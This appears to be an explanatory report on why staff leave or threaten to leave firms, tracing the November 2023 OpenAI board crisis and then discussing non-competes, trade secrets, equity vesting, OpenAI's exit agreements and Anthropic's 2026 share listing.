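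| People already gone | Value of staying | Best choice if the other job is worth 6 | Best choice if it is worth 9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | Stay | Stay |
| 11 | 8.9 | Stay | Leave |
| 41 | 5.9 | Leave | Leave |

Even when they have a better offer, everyone prefers to stay as long as the others do. So the same people, with the same opinions of their employer, may all stay or all leave. A survey of average discontent would not show which was more likely.

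Discontent still matters, since a bad decision that made staying worth 1 less to everyone would lower the threshold with the ordinary job from 40 departures to 30. But the standing offer alone lowers it from 40 to 10, and a rival can make such an offer overnight. The offer also reduces what someone loses by leaving while everyone else stays, from 4 with the ordinary job to 1 with the better one. The offer has to cover everybody, though. If the rival has room for only 20 people, the fiftieth to leave can't rely on it.

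A public list of signatures changes how many colleagues people expect to leave. Suppose an employee with an outside job worth 6 thinks that either 10 or 50 colleagues will leave, with equal probability. On average she expects 30 departures, which would make staying worth 7, so she stays. If she then sees a list of 50 people who say they are leaving, and believes them, staying is worth only 5, so she leaves too.

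A leader can take a whole group past the threshold at once. With the standing offer in place, 11 people who leave together reduce the value of staying to 8.9, which gives the other 89 a reason to follow. If only nine leave, staying is still worth 9.1 and the run stops, even though average discontent is almost the same. Rosenblatt's colleagues had both a leader and a new firm to join, which may help explain why 40 of them left on the same day.

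Managers can use pledges too. In 2014 the chairman of Patton Boggs, a law firm that was losing partners, asked each remaining partner to commit to stay, and about 90% agreed. The promises were unenforceable, but Morley reports that almost all the partners stayed long enough to complete a merger with a stronger firm, which stopped the run.

### When people threaten to leave but hope to stay

In a run, people leave, usually because they expect to do better elsewhere. Staff who make an exit threat say they will leave unless management changes a decision, but they generally hope to stay. Each person who joins a run makes the firm a worse place for those who remain, while each person who joins an exit threat makes management more likely to give in, in which case nobody has to leave. People who sign a letter therefore give up much less than people who leave, and the 700 signatures on the letter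 from OpenAI's staff in 2023 don't prove that 700 people would have left.

A threat to leave is credible if the people who make it would rather leave than stay once management has refused. Otherwise it is a bluff. Suppose the board of the 100-person company makes a decision that reduces the value of staying from 10 to 8. An employee who threatens to leave on her own is bluffing if her outside job is worth 6, but her threat is credible if the job is worth 9. A guaranteed job, like the one Microsoft offered OpenAI's staff, can make a threat credible without changing anyone's opinion of the board.

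A group's threat to leave can be credible even when each member would be bluffing alone. If the decision stands, staying is worth 8 − 0.1n, where n is the number of people who have left, so even the job worth 6 is better once n exceeds 20. The employees will all want to leave if they expect that many departures, and will stay if they expect none. The board has to guess which will happen, and the employees may not know either.

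The board can look for steps that would make little sense as a bluff, such as resigning, signing a contract with a competitor or renting an office. It has to judge separately how much harm the departures would do.

As a law firm shrinks, a star partner's threat to leave becomes both more damaging and more credible. Each remaining star matters more to the firm, and because creditors might reclaim the pay, Morley suggests that $2 million at a failing firm could be worth no more than $1 million at a healthy one. Giving in can then make things worse, because a raise for one partner comes out of the others' shares and gives them more reason to leave. Reversing an unpopular decision need not have this effect, so a board may be able to end an exit threat with a single concession, even though one concession would not stop a run.

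### Why salaried employees have less reason to run

Most people at an AI lab are employees rather than partners. A colleague's departure does not automatically reduce their salaries, and they have no share of the company's debts. In Morley's cases, relatively few salaried lawyers and other staff chose to leave before the firm collapsed. Their fixed pay may not be the only reason, since junior lawyers seldom have clients to take with them and so have worse options elsewhere.

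Equity pay makes employees a little more like partners. Suppose a researcher would earn $300,000 in salary and $700,000 in shares over the next year. If departures halve the value of the shares, staying is worth $650,000, and she might now accept a rival's $800,000 offer that she would have refused before. Her unvested shares, which she has yet to earn and would lose by leaving, give her less reason to stay just when the company most needs her. She may also want to follow close collaborators who leave, whatever happens to her pay.

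An employee has less reason than a partner to leave quickly. She can sign a letter and wait a week to see whether the board gives in, and she usually loses little by doing so. A partner who stays another month in an insolvent firm may have to return that month's pay.

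## How OpenAI's staff reversed their board's decision in November 2023

OpenAI's staff sent their letter on Monday 20 November 2023, and the board had reversed its decision by Wednesday. Much of the evidence about that week comes from *Musk v. Altman*, a lawsuit brought by Elon Musk, who co-founded OpenAI and left in 2018. He sued the company, its leaders and Microsoft for betraying OpenAI's nonprofit purpose, which they deny. The case produced depositions in 2025, a jury trial in Oakland, California, in spring 2026, and many private text messages from that week. Most of the witnesses had money or a reputation at stake, so the messages are sometimes more reliable than what their writers said years later.

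### Friday: a dismissal with a successor ready

OpenAI's nonprofit had six directors. Altman, the chairman Greg Brockman and the chief scientist Ilya Sutskever worked at the company, while Helen Toner, Adam D'Angelo and Tasha McCauley did not. According to the *Ilya Sutskever deposition transcript* (2025), Sutskever had considered removing Altman for at least a year but had waited until most of the board was no longer obviously friendly with Altman. The outside directors asked Sutskever for evidence, and he sent them a 52-page memo that accused Altman of a "consistent pattern of lying". Most or all of its screenshots came from Mira Murati, the chief technology officer. Sutskever did not check her claims with the other people they concerned. He kept the memo from Altman because he expected Altman to make the discussions disappear.

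On 16 November these four directors signed a document that dismissed Altman and made Murati interim chief executive, as Field (2026) reports in *Mira Murati’s deposition pulled back the curtain on Sam Altman’s ouster*. They told Altman by video call the next day and announced publicly that he had not been "consistently candid" with them. According to Lopatto (2026), Altman testified that he warned them a blog post would throw things into chaos, and that they said it was too late to stop it.

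That afternoon the board still looked strong. It had the law on its side, and Murati, its chosen successor, knew the company and had supplied much of the case against Altman. Its outside option, meaning how well it could pursue its mission if Altman never came back, seemed to be the same company and staff under Murati. Sutskever said in his deposition that he hadn't expected employees to feel strongly either way.

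### Saturday: resignations and a possible merger

Brockman resigned in protest, as did Jakub Pachocki and Szymon Sidor, who helped lead the work on OpenAI's main models. SemiAnalysis' *Microsoft Swallows OpenAI’s Core Team* (2023) reported that most employees, including Murati, publicly backed Altman on Saturday night, many by posting hearts online.

The plan depended most on Murati's support. Toner testified that Murati had been "remarkably passive" after the dismissal and seemed uninterested in telling her team that she had helped to bring it about. Murati had told the directors that she didn't want to be interim chief executive unless they could "legitimize" their decision. Toner thought Murati herself was pivotal to doing that. Toner said Murati was waiting to see which side would win and didn't realise that her own choice would decide it.

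The executives then told the board that OpenAI would be destroyed unless Altman returned. Toner replied that this could be consistent with the mission. If all the directors had believed that, the staff would have had little leverage, because the board could have accepted the worst they could do. Toner's position was also more believable than an ordinary director's would have been, since the outside directors apparently held little or no stake in the company. But the support of Sutskever, one of the four directors who had voted for the dismissal, was already weak. He said he could imagine OpenAI's destruction being consistent with the mission only in extreme circumstances, and that his answer at the time was "definitely" no.

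The board also considered merging OpenAI with Anthropic, a rival lab led by Dario and Daniela Amodei, who had both worked at OpenAI. Sutskever recalled that the proposal came up on Saturday or Sunday and would have put Anthropic's leaders in charge. He did not know whether Toner or Anthropic had made the first approach. He said Anthropic's leaders were excited on a call with the directors but raised practical obstacles, which he could not specify, and that the talks ended very soon after they began. He opposed the merger but said the other directors were "a lot more supportive".

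The board badly lacked people who could run a leading AI lab and did not take their lead from Altman, and a merger would have provided them. It would not have stopped OpenAI's own researchers from leaving, and it would still have taken time to work out who supplied the computers. But even a slow merger would have given the board a believable answer to the claim that OpenAI could not survive without Altman, and the board had no such answer once the talks lapsed.

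### Sunday: a new chief executive and a new employer

The directors spent part of the weekend negotiating with Altman. In 78 text messages with Murati between Sunday evening and Monday morning, Altman wrote that D'Angelo was trying to get the board to agree to a "configuration", and that he and Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, had told D'Angelo it didn't work. Apparently unsure that he would win, Altman also told Murati he was "still willing to just walk away" if that would help.

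By then Murati, acting as interim chief executive, had rehired him. The board replaced her that night with Emmett Shear, a co-founder of the video-streaming site Twitch, and told employees that removing Altman was "the only path" to defend the mission. The board could fill the job, but Shear brought no team with him and did not defend what the board had done. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2023) reported that he said the removal had been handled "very badly" and promised to hire an independent investigator to report within 30 days.

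Microsoft had been preparing for a break-up since Saturday. Its lawyers had drawn up papers for a new subsidiary and were ready to file them as soon as the state office opened, according to court exhibits described in Slashdot's *The Microsoft-OpenAI Files*. Late on Sunday, Nadella announced in *A statement from Microsoft Chairman and CEO Satya Nadella* (2023) that Altman and Brockman would join Microsoft together with colleagues. The company offered a job to anyone at OpenAI who wanted to follow. In the same statement, Nadella welcomed Shear and promised to keep working with OpenAI, so Microsoft would have a role whether OpenAI's staff stayed or left.

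Nadella said at the trial that he made the offer because he feared employees would leave en masse, and he did not want them to found a separate company or go to competitors. "We wanted to hang on to the band," he said, as quoted in Courthouse News' *Microsoft CEO calls OpenAI ‘amateur city’ in Musk-Altman feud*. That may well have been his reason, but the offer also made it much easier for employees to leave OpenAI.

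### Monday: the letter

The staff wrote that they might quit and join Microsoft unless the whole board resigned and Altman and Brockman returned. A copy of their letter that ABC News obtained on Monday had nearly 600 signatures (Zahn, 2023, *Sam Altman hired by Microsoft, OpenAI employees threaten to quit*). By the end of the day about 700 of 770 employees had signed, and Field puts the eventual number above 750. Murati's name came first. Sutskever, who had helped dismiss Altman three days earlier, also signed and said publicly that he regretted his part.

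The organisers were less confident than one might expect from the numbers. When Altman asked whether it was time to send the letter, Murati said it "wouldn't matter", because the directors "don't care if everyone quits" and only wanted to keep Altman away from advanced AI. She became more hopeful after Sutskever signed, and told Microsoft's chief technology officer that the board was close to resigning.

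The board still had all its legal powers. D'Angelo, Toner and McCauley could outvote Sutskever three to one, and employees could not remove a director, however many of them signed. The three directors could refuse and try to rebuild with whoever stayed, or they could agree to give up their seats in return for conditions.

Toner's testimony helps explain why they traded. She said that Microsoft's offer "changed the calculus for us" about how best to pursue the mission, made the staff's threat to leave much more credible, and gave Altman more leverage to demand his job back (Luciano-Adams, 2026, *Microsoft CEO Testifies in Oakland Trial, Defends Partnership with OpenAI*).

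It probably also changed what the board could achieve by refusing. If OpenAI had collapsed on Saturday, a company the directors no longer trusted might have stopped building powerful AI. By Monday, a collapse would have left Altman and many of the same researchers continuing their work at Microsoft, where no nonprofit board could overrule them. A director who was willing to see OpenAI close for the sake of its mission now had much less reason to let it collapse.

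### Wednesday: the settlement

On 22 November the board announced that Altman would return as chief executive. The staff had demanded that every director resign, but only Toner, McCauley and Sutskever left the board. D'Angelo stayed, and two new directors joined him. Altman had to accept an internal investigation into his conduct, as Meyer (2023) noted in *The OpenAI outcome is pretty ideal for Microsoft*, and he did not regain his board seat until March 2024.

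The old directors could win these terms because only they could appoint new directors. OpenAI's current chairman, Bret Taylor, testified that the outgoing board had technically chosen its successors. But Microsoft had considerable influence. Nadella admitted objecting to two candidates, Diane Greene and Bing Gordon, over their ties to competitors, according to GeekWire. He said Altman and others at OpenAI had asked for his views and that the board could have ignored what he said. Microsoft also gained the right to send an observer to board meetings.

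### Whether the staff would have gone

Several people at OpenAI later described the threat as partly a bluff. DailyAI's *OpenAI employees confess to using open letter as a bargaining chip* quotes a former employee who told Business Insider that it was "sort of a bluff that ultimately worked". Employees saw Microsoft as slow and bureaucratic, and Microsoft had promised only verbally to match their pay. Best of AI's *OpenAI employees really really did not want to go work for Microsoft*, a summary of the same article, adds that they thought Microsoft was unlikely to match their shares. These accounts come from a few anonymous people who spoke after the staff had won.

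The staff's threat to move to Microsoft was a bluff only for those who would rather have stayed at OpenAI without Altman. Nearly all of them probably preferred OpenAI under Altman to Microsoft, but that alone didn't make the threat a bluff.

That choice could have been close. Wccftech's *OpenAI employees did not want to work for Microsoft* gives typical pay as a salary starting at $300,000 plus shares worth $2 million over four years, or $800,000 a year in all. Suppose an engineer on that package expected the shares to lose three-quarters of their value without Altman. Staying would be worth $425,000 a year. If Microsoft offered the same package but she counted on getting only half of the shares, moving would be worth $550,000. She would move unless avoiding Microsoft was worth more than $125,000 a year to her. With slightly different guesses about the shares, she would stay.

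OpenAI's researchers also had options besides Microsoft. According to Fortune (2023), Marc Benioff, chief executive of the software company Salesforce, publicly offered to match the pay of any OpenAI researcher who resigned. On Monday morning Murati asked Nadella to show support publicly so that OpenAI would not "lose researchers to Demis or Elon", meaning Google DeepMind and Musk's company xAI. She seems to have expected researchers to leave, and not only for Microsoft.

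The best sign that some staff were willing to leave is that Brockman, Pachocki and Sidor had resigned before anyone wrote the letter and before Microsoft announced a new team. Probably far fewer than 700 people would have ended up at Microsoft, but enough senior researchers would likely have left within weeks to break up the teams that built OpenAI's models. The board had no means of replacing them, so the directors had reason to worry even if they doubted some of the signatures.

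### What the threat needed to work

The threat to resign depended first on the staff being hard to replace. If OpenAI could have hired other people to do the same work by the new year, Shear could have accepted the resignations. *Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance*, a chapter in the Harvard Law Review, calls the workforce "irreplaceable". That goes further than the evidence, since the board never tried to replace the staff, but it was enough that they would be hard to replace quickly.

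Microsoft's offer was nearly as important, and it was worth more than an ordinary job offer. A researcher who joined a software company with no large computers would have had to stop work on large models. Sutskever told the court that funding makes the difference between "an ant and a cat", because without it there is no big computer. Microsoft already ran the computers that OpenAI used and held a licence to its technology, so the team could have carried on from close to where it had stopped. SemiAnalysis guessed that even a less smooth transfer might delay the work by only four to six months. Nadella said at the trial that Microsoft's position would not have disappeared if OpenAI had imploded.

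Microsoft therefore weakened the board in two ways. Its offer to hire OpenAI's staff made it easier for them to leave, and it supplied the computers the board would have needed to carry on without them. Nadella did not have to threaten to cut OpenAI off. He publicly promised to keep supporting it, but this did little to reassure the directors because he had just offered to hire their employees.

Without Microsoft, the staff might still have won, but more slowly and less surely. Altman could have raised money for a new company, which Nadella said he wanted to prevent. Thrive Capital and other investors were already campaigning for his return, and some considered writing down their stakes to zero to put pressure on the board, according to the South China Morning Post's *Nearly all OpenAI staff threaten to go to Microsoft unless board quits*. But a new company would have had to find computers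 and rebuild its models. In the months that took, the board could have made counter-offers, and staff with mortgages or work visas might have reconsidered.

Some directors might not have minded a smaller OpenAI. One witness at the trial, quoted by The Mendocino Voice (2026), said that large amounts of computing power were needed for commercial products but "not necessarily needed to achieve the mission". A board that took this view could have kept a modest research group and let the other staff leave. But it would have had to accept Altman building the most powerful models somewhere else, which is hard to reconcile with dismissing him because it didn't trust him to build them.

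A pending sale of employees' shares made the letter more popular. The sale valued OpenAI at $86 billion and was due to close at the beginning of December. The buyers had not yet sent the money, and Fortune (2023) described the deal as good as dead without Altman. One employee told Business Insider that Altman was "not the best CEO", but that millions of dollars in equity were at stake. This gave people who didn't care who ran the company a strong reason to sign. It is less clear that the reversal depended on the sale. Leaving for Microsoft would not have saved it either, so it gave staff a reason to want Altman back but little extra reason to leave.

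Loyalty and peer pressure are harder to measure. The same article reported that some employees felt pressure to sign. A commenter on the forum LessWrong, who had no inside information, suggested in *Why did OpenAI employees sign* that nobody would want to be among the few who hadn't signed if Altman came back. The rise from nearly 600 signatures to more than 700 fits that explanation, since each new signature made those who hadn't signed more conspicuous. But peer pressure explains the last few hundred signatures better than the first few hundred, and the board would have faced much the same problem if only 400 people had signed, including most of the senior researchers.

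The directors weakened their position further by not explaining their decision. They gave one vague sentence in public, and SemiAnalysis reported that they had not explained themselves even inside the company. Nadella testified that he could not get a clear answer from them either, and he called the affair "amateur city". Employees who wondered whether Altman had misled the board had no evidence to weigh against the opinion of nearly all their colleagues. The board could have fixed this quickly, unlike Microsoft's licence or the shortage of researchers.

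### Whether the board defeated itself

Fried and Reiter (2026), in *AI Corporate Governance and Ben & Jerry’s Risk*, use the term "self-appointed mission guardians" for directors like OpenAI's, who can override investors for the sake of a mission and whom nobody outside the board can vote out. They argue that the board almost wiped out OpenAI's investors and also set back its own cause. Altman stayed, and most of the directors who had worried about him left. Researchers with a reputation for caution later left too, including Sutskever and Murati, who founded competing companies.

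Fried and Reiter compare the OpenAI case with that of Ben & Jerry's, the ice cream maker, whose independent directors announced in 2021 that its Israeli licensee would lose its licence. The parent company, Unilever, overrode them and enabled the licensee to sell the ice cream there permanently. Fried and Reiter write that the directors in both cases got the opposite of what they wanted.

The feared harm to investors mostly did not happen. OpenAI was worth $852 billion by the time of the trial, so investors who held on did extremely well. Harm to the mission is more plausible. Toner and McCauley wrote in 2024 that senior safety-focused people had left after Altman's return, but nobody knows who would have stayed if the board had never acted. Sutskever said he left in 2024 because he had a "big new vision" that suited a new company better. Murati testified that her complaints about Altman were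 "completely management related", so she does not fit well as an example of a safety advocate driven out by the board's mistake. Fried and Reiter also allow that the directors may have had reasons other than safety.

They doubt that directors accountable to investors would have caused such a crisis. Such directors would probably have consulted Microsoft, OpenAI's largest investor, before dismissing anyone. But people with money at risk can also misjudge how many employees will follow a leader. Maurice Saatchi's board removed him because shareholders wanted it to, and his removal led colleagues and clients to leave.

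One reply to Fried and Reiter is that the board failed because it prepared badly, and that a better prepared board with the same powers might have succeeded. Sutskever, a member of the board at the time, called the process "rushed" and the board "inexperienced". *The Fall and Rise of Sam Altman*, which summarises a book by the journalist Keach Hagey, likewise says the board failed to persuade executives and employees that Altman should go.

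The board could have prepared better, starting by getting Murati to agree to tell her colleagues why she had raised concerns. The staff would then have heard the case from someone they worked for. The board could also have interviewed the people named in the memo, instead of relying on Murati's account of what they thought, and had a written explanation ready for Friday afternoon. These steps only had to persuade enough staff to keep the first departures below the threshold at which the rest would follow.

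But each of these steps meant telling more people, and Sutskever had kept the circle small because he feared what Altman would do if he found out. Telling Microsoft would have been riskier still. Nadella testified that the board's reasons did not convince him, and he might well have sided with Altman if the board had told him a week earlier. A careful board would therefore have had to choose between keeping its plan secret and building support for it first. This board chose secrecy and had little support to fall back on.

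With more preparation, the directors would probably have won a better settlement, and perhaps more of them would have kept their seats. They would still have found it difficult to hold out altogether while Microsoft was willing to hire the whole staff. The easiest improvement would have been to wait two or three weeks, until the share sale had closed and employees had received their money. Employees would then have had less to lose from a change of chief executive, although people who have just been paid can also find it easier to quit.

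## What makes leaving costly: contracts, law and pay

When Microsoft offered jobs to OpenAI's staff in November 2023, the staff could have started the following week, because California does not enforce employees' agreements not to work for competitors. In many other American states and in Britain, their contracts might have kept some of them out of similar work for months, and the board would have had less to fear from their letter threatening to leave.

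A promise of this kind, called a non-compete clause, lowers b, the staff's outside option in the bargaining formula. In the firm of stars, a one-year ban that cut b from 70 to 30 would raise the owner's share of the 100 from 20 to (100 + 10 − 30)/2 = 40. But the owner's outside option would still be only 10, because the clause would not help the owner replace the stars if they resigned anyway.

### Promises not to join a competitor

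California's ban on non-competes dates from 1872. Section 16600 of its Business and Professions Code voids contracts that restrain anyone from engaging in a lawful profession, trade or business. One of the few exceptions covers people who sell their company, so a buyer can still bind a start-up's founders. Since 2024 state law has also voided non-competes that employees signed elsewhere.

In April 2024 the Federal Trade Commission issued a rule that would have banned nearly all non-competes nationwide, apart from existing ones for senior executives. A federal judge in Texas set the rule aside that August, two weeks before it was due to take effect, because the commission had no power to make it. The commission dropped its appeal in September 2025, which left the matter to the states.

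Professional rules bar American law firms from using non-competes, even in states that allow them for other employers, partly so that clients can keep the lawyer they want. Some firms instead make partners give up money if they leave. In *Howard v. Babcock* (1993), the California Supreme Court let a law firm hold back money from partners who left to compete, as long as the amount was reasonable.

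British courts enforce a non-compete if it protects a legitimate interest, such as trade secrets, and goes no further than is reasonable. Employers also use garden leave, under which staff who have resigned stay on the payroll but cannot work for anyone else. Al-Sibai's *Google Is Allegedly Paying Top AI Researchers to Just Sit Around* relays a Business Insider report that some of Google DeepMind's British staff had to wait six months after quitting, and a few had to wait a year.

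The noncompete leave is paid, so it mainly harms a person's career. A former DeepMind employee quoted in TechRepublic's *Some AI Talent 'In Despair' Reportedly About Google DeepMind's Noncompete Rules* asked, "Who wants to sign you for starting in a year?" A researcher's knowledge of training models also becomes less useful to the next employer after a year away.

Garden leave works better against a few departures than against a walk-out. If five researchers resign, the employer can afford to pay them for six months while it trains replacements. If 500 resign, it has to pay them all while they don't work, and it has nobody to replace them.

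British employers may soon lose some of these powers. In September 2026 Inherent Labs, an AI start-up founded by former DeepMind staff, published an open letter in which 20 founders opposed non-competes, long notice periods and garden leave (Syzov, 2026, *Велика Британія планує скасувати правила неконкуренції*). On 9 October the Prime Minister, Andy Burnham, said some companies had gone "too far" with such practices and promised legislation (James, 2026, *Non-compete clauses which ‘trap’ workers to be prevented under new law*).

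It is unclear how far the law will go. The headline of Tech.eu's *UK to ban non-compete clauses, marking boon for startup and scaleups* (2026) called it a ban, but the law firm Littler's summary, *UK Government Promises Reform of Non-Compete Clauses*, describes a plan to restrict non-competes. The Budget later that month gave employers little more detail, according to Law360's *Budget Offers Slim Clarity On UK's Employment Law Priorities*. Ward-Brennan (2026), in *Banning non-competes is a hollow victory*, expects firms to rely more on garden leave. That seems likely unless the law also limits notice periods, which Syzov reports the government will consider.

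### What the mobility studies found

Massachusetts enforced non-competes, while California banned them. In *The Legal Infrastructure of High Technology Industrial Districts* (1999), Ronald Gilson argued that California's ban helped Silicon Valley overtake its main rival, the Route 128 district near Boston. The sociologist AnnaLee Saxenian had attributed the Valley's success to its culture of changing jobs and swapping ideas. Gilson replied that the law had made this culture possible.

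His argument depends on a conflict between what suits one employer and what suits all of them. Each would like to hold on to its own engineers while hiring freely from everyone else. If they all succeed in holding on, know-how stops spreading and the whole district suffers. California's ban prevented this by accident, since its authors in 1872 were not thinking about computers. (Some of the Valley's large employers later tried to get around the problem by secretly agreeing not to recruit from one another.)

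Fallick, Fleischman and Rebitzer (2006) tested part of this in *Job-Hopping in Silicon Valley*. They found that college-educated men in the Valley's computer industry changed employers about 40% more often than the average in their sample. Rates were also high in computer clusters elsewhere in California, as Gilson's theory predicts. But Californians in other industries changed jobs no more often than people outside the state, so the law can't be the whole explanation.

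Michigan provides a cleaner test. In 1985 it passed an antitrust law that also repealed its old ban on non-competes, apparently by accident. *Mobility, Skills, and the Michigan Non-Compete Experiment* (Marx, Strumsky and Fleming, 2009) used patent records to follow inventors before and after the change. The rate at which Michigan's inventors changed employers fell by about 8% relative to the rate in states that still did not enforce non-competes.

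The 8% is an average over all inventors, many of whom had probably not signed a non-compete, so the effect on those who had was probably larger. Mobility fell most among inventors who had firm-specific skills or worked in narrow technical fields. A specialist's best alternative employers are usually direct competitors, which a non-compete rules out. Someone who trains very large language models is in much the same position.

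Garmaise (2011), in *Ties That Truly Bind*, studied top executives at listed American companies. About 70% of the companies used non-compete clauses for these executives. He scored how strictly each state enforced the clauses, from 0 to 12, and looked at changes in the law in Texas, Florida and Louisiana. Tougher enforcement made executives more likely to stay. It also shifted their pay towards salary and reduced it overall, as the bargaining formula predicts when b falls.

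It is still unclear whether non-competes help or harm investment. Garmaise found that companies spent less on research and equipment per employee when enforcement got tougher. He suggests that managers who can't take their skills elsewhere have less reason to improve them, and that this outweighs employers' greater willingness to train them. But Jeffers (2024) found in *The Impact of Restricting Labor Mobility on Corporate Investment and Entrepreneurship* that established knowledge-intensive firms invested more after enforcement got tougher, although fewer people left to start companies.

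The evidence on mobility is more consistent. Hawaii banned non-competes for technology workers in 2015. Balasubramanian and colleagues (2022) found in *Locked In?* that these workers then changed jobs 11% more often and that new hires' pay rose 4%. Effects of around 10% are useful to an employer but far too small to prevent a workforce from leaving. These studies also measure ordinary departures, so they can't show how a non-compete would affect hundreds of people who threaten to leave together.

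AI labs can keep most of their people without such clauses. The venture capital firm SignalFire reported in 2025 that two-year retention was 80% at Anthropic and 78% at Google DeepMind. It was 67% at OpenAI, which is under the same Californian law as Anthropic.

### Secrets that a researcher may not take

A lab that can't stop people from joining a competitor can still sue over trade secrets they take with them. A trade secret is information that is valuable because others don't know it and that its owner takes reasonable steps to protect. Model weights and training code easily qualify. A researcher's general sense of what tends to work doesn't qualify, but her memory of a particular failed experiment is harder to classify.

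Courts disagree about how far trade secret law can keep a person out of a job. In *PepsiCo v. Redmond* (1995), a federal appeals court upheld an order that kept a former PepsiCo manager out of a similar job at Quaker for about five months, on the grounds that he could hardly do it without drawing on PepsiCo's plans. California's courts reject this reasoning. The federal Defend Trade Secrets Act of 2016 also requires judges to have evidence that someone is likely to misuse her knowledge, not just that she has it, before they restrict her employment.

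The main lawsuit between AI labs failed. In 2025 xAI sued Xuechen Li, an engineer who had accepted a job at OpenAI, and accused him of copying confidential files. A judge temporarily barred him from working on generative AI for a competitor. xAI then sued OpenAI, but Judge Rita Lin dismissed that case on 15 June 2026, ruling that xAI had not shown that OpenAI induced Li to take secrets, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI wins dismissal of trade secret lawsuit by Elon Musk’s xAI* (2026).

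xAI had already rewritten its complaint once. It still had not plausibly alleged that OpenAI knowingly obtained or used confidential information from xAI's former employees, as Law360's *Judge Tosses XAI Trade Secret Case Against OpenAI* explains. The dismissal was with prejudice, Chen (2026) reported in *xAI's lawsuit accusing OpenAI of stealing trade secrets has been thrown out*, which means that xAI can't file the same claims again.

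A hiring company sometimes pays the former employer. In 2018 Uber gave Waymo, Google's sister company for self-driving cars, shares worth about $245 million to settle a suit over an engineer who had downloaded some 14,000 files before he left. Waymo had evidence of the downloads, however. Trade-secret law is a serious risk for people who copy files but a small one, at least in California, for people who take only what they remember. OpenAI's staff would have faced even less risk in moving to Microsoft in 2023, because Microsoft already had a licence to OpenAI's technology.

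### What unvested shares cost a leaver

For most AI researchers, the strongest reason to stay is pay they have not yet earned. Suppose a lab gives a researcher shares worth $4 million that vest evenly over four years. If she leaves after two, she forfeits half of them. If the price has tripled since she joined, that half is worth $6 million.

A rival has to match her salary and replace that $6 million if she is to be no worse off over the next two years. If the rival's shares also vest evenly over four years, only half of a new grant will vest in that time, so it has to offer her $12 million in shares.

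| Share price since she joined | Value she keeps | Value she forfeits | New four-year grant that would match it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Halved | $1 million | $1 million | $2 million |
| Unchanged | $2 million | $2 million | $4 million |
| Tripled | $6 million | $6 million | $12 million |

Vesting therefore makes leaving expensive, and a rich competitor can compensate the researcher for the shares she gives up, but a university can't. It also gives the employer some power over people who stay, because they usually lose their unvested shares if the company dismisses them. The incentive to stay weakens as the shares vest, and six months before the end of the four years, the researcher has only an eighth of her grant left to lose.

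Employers deal with this by making new grants before the old ones run out. The Verge reported in August 2025 that OpenAI was giving about 1,000 researchers and engineers special bonuses, some worth millions of dollars, paid out over two years. But competition for recruits can force an employer to loosen its terms. The Wall Street Journal reported in December 2025 that OpenAI had dropped its requirement that new employees wait six months before any shares vested.

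Buying out a whole workforce is expensive but possible. If 700 OpenAI employees had each left with half of a typical $2 million grant unvested, Microsoft would have needed about $700 million to replace what they lost, before allowing for any rise in the share price. By comparison, Microsoft had already invested $13 billion in OpenAI.

Meta's offers in 2025 were much larger per person. Altman said in June that Meta had offered some of his staff signing bonuses of $100 million, but a Meta executive told colleagues that this was an exaggeration. The New York Times reported that a 24-year-old researcher, Matt Deitke, accepted about $250 million over four years after turning down half as much. According to The Wall Street Journal, Andrew Tulloch, a co-founder of the start-up Thinking Machines Lab, refused a package that could have reached $1.5 billion over at least six years. Meta disputed that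 description. Tulloch joined Meta two months later.

Shares in a private company are hard to sell, which can lead employees to leave for a listed company whose shares they can sell. An employee share sale removes that reason to leave. In October 2025, more than 600 current and former OpenAI employees sold $6.6 billion of shares, according to Huxiu's *IPO暴富之后，ANT员工居然不花钱？* (2026), or about $11 million each on average. A sale can help a company keep people who need cash for a house, but it can also give them enough money to quit. If the company decides who may take part, it keeps some control even over vested shares.

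### OpenAI's exit agreements

OpenAI used to expect departing staff to sign a lifelong promise not to criticise the company, and those who refused could lose their vested equity. The agreement also forbade them to reveal that it existed. The journalist Kelsey Piper revealed these terms in Vox in May 2024. Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher who had resigned that spring, refused to sign although he believed this would cost him about 85% of his family's wealth.

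Altman replied that OpenAI had never taken back anyone's vested equity. He said he was embarrassed by the provision and had not known about it. Piper then published company documents, some with his signature, that gave OpenAI broad power to cancel former employees' equity or bar them from share sales. She also reported that the company had pressed some departing employees to sign within days. Within a week of the first article, OpenAI told former employees that it would not cancel their vested equity, and it released most of them from the promise.

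The provision meant that people could lose pay they had already earned. If the researcher in the example had left after the price tripled, she would have forfeited $6 million by leaving and could have lost the $6 million she had kept by refusing to sign. Unlike the threat of losing unvested pay, this threat would not have faded with time.

OpenAI's terms mainly raised the cost of criticising the company after leaving. They didn't make leaving itself much more expensive, because anyone willing to stay quiet could keep their shares. This matters to a board or an executive in a dispute, because people who explain why they left are more likely to persuade colleagues to follow. OpenAI withdrew the terms because of publicity and staff anger, without a court order.

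### What changes when a lab lists its shares

Anthropic sold shares to the public on 19 November 2026 at $83 each. At that price its 5,300 employees held about $232 billion, or an average of $44 million each, according to Fore (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO is set to make the average employee*. The typical employee had less, because at least 400 early hires held $100 million or more. If the $232 billion includes the seven founders, who held about $19.9 billion each, the average for everyone else was about $17.5 million.

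Employees other than the founders could sell at most 10% of their shares on the first trading day, and Fore reports that another 35% becomes available after Anthropic publishes its results for 2026. An employee with $20 million in shares could have sold $2 million in November and can sell another $7 million in early 2027 if the price holds.

A lock-up, which limits early sales of shares, gives people much less reason to stay than vesting does. Someone who resigns loses her unvested shares but keeps her locked-up ones and only has to wait to sell them. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Filing Outlines Early Resale Dates as Selby Warns on AI Market* (2026) shows that the allowance for first-day sales covered both former and current employees. A lock-up can still delay someone who needs cash to found a company.

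Anthropic also restricts how its staff sell shares. After the first two selling periods, most ordinary employees must use plans that fix the timing and size of sales in advance, and many must wait 60 days before a plan's first sale, according to Huxiu. Listed companies usually let ordinary staff trade freely for a few weeks after each set of results. Before the listing, Dong reported in *Anthropic考虑IPO后要求所有员工按固定计划卖股* that Anthropic wanted to keep sharing information widely inside the company without exposing people to insider-trading charges. Spreading out the sales would also put less pressure on the share price.

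The cost of leaving now changes daily with that price. Anthropic's shares fell as low as $73.85 on 25 November and closed at $106.45 on 30 November. A researcher with 100,000 unvested shares would have forfeited about $7.4 million by resigning at the low and $10.6 million five days later. Further sales could push the price down. MarketWatch's *The hidden catch in Anthropic's IPO* (2026) counts about 1.3 billion more shares, including some held by business partners, that holders can sell between 15 December and 2 February. If those sales lower the price, the staff's unvested shares will be worth less and competitors will pay less to replace those shares when they recruit staff.

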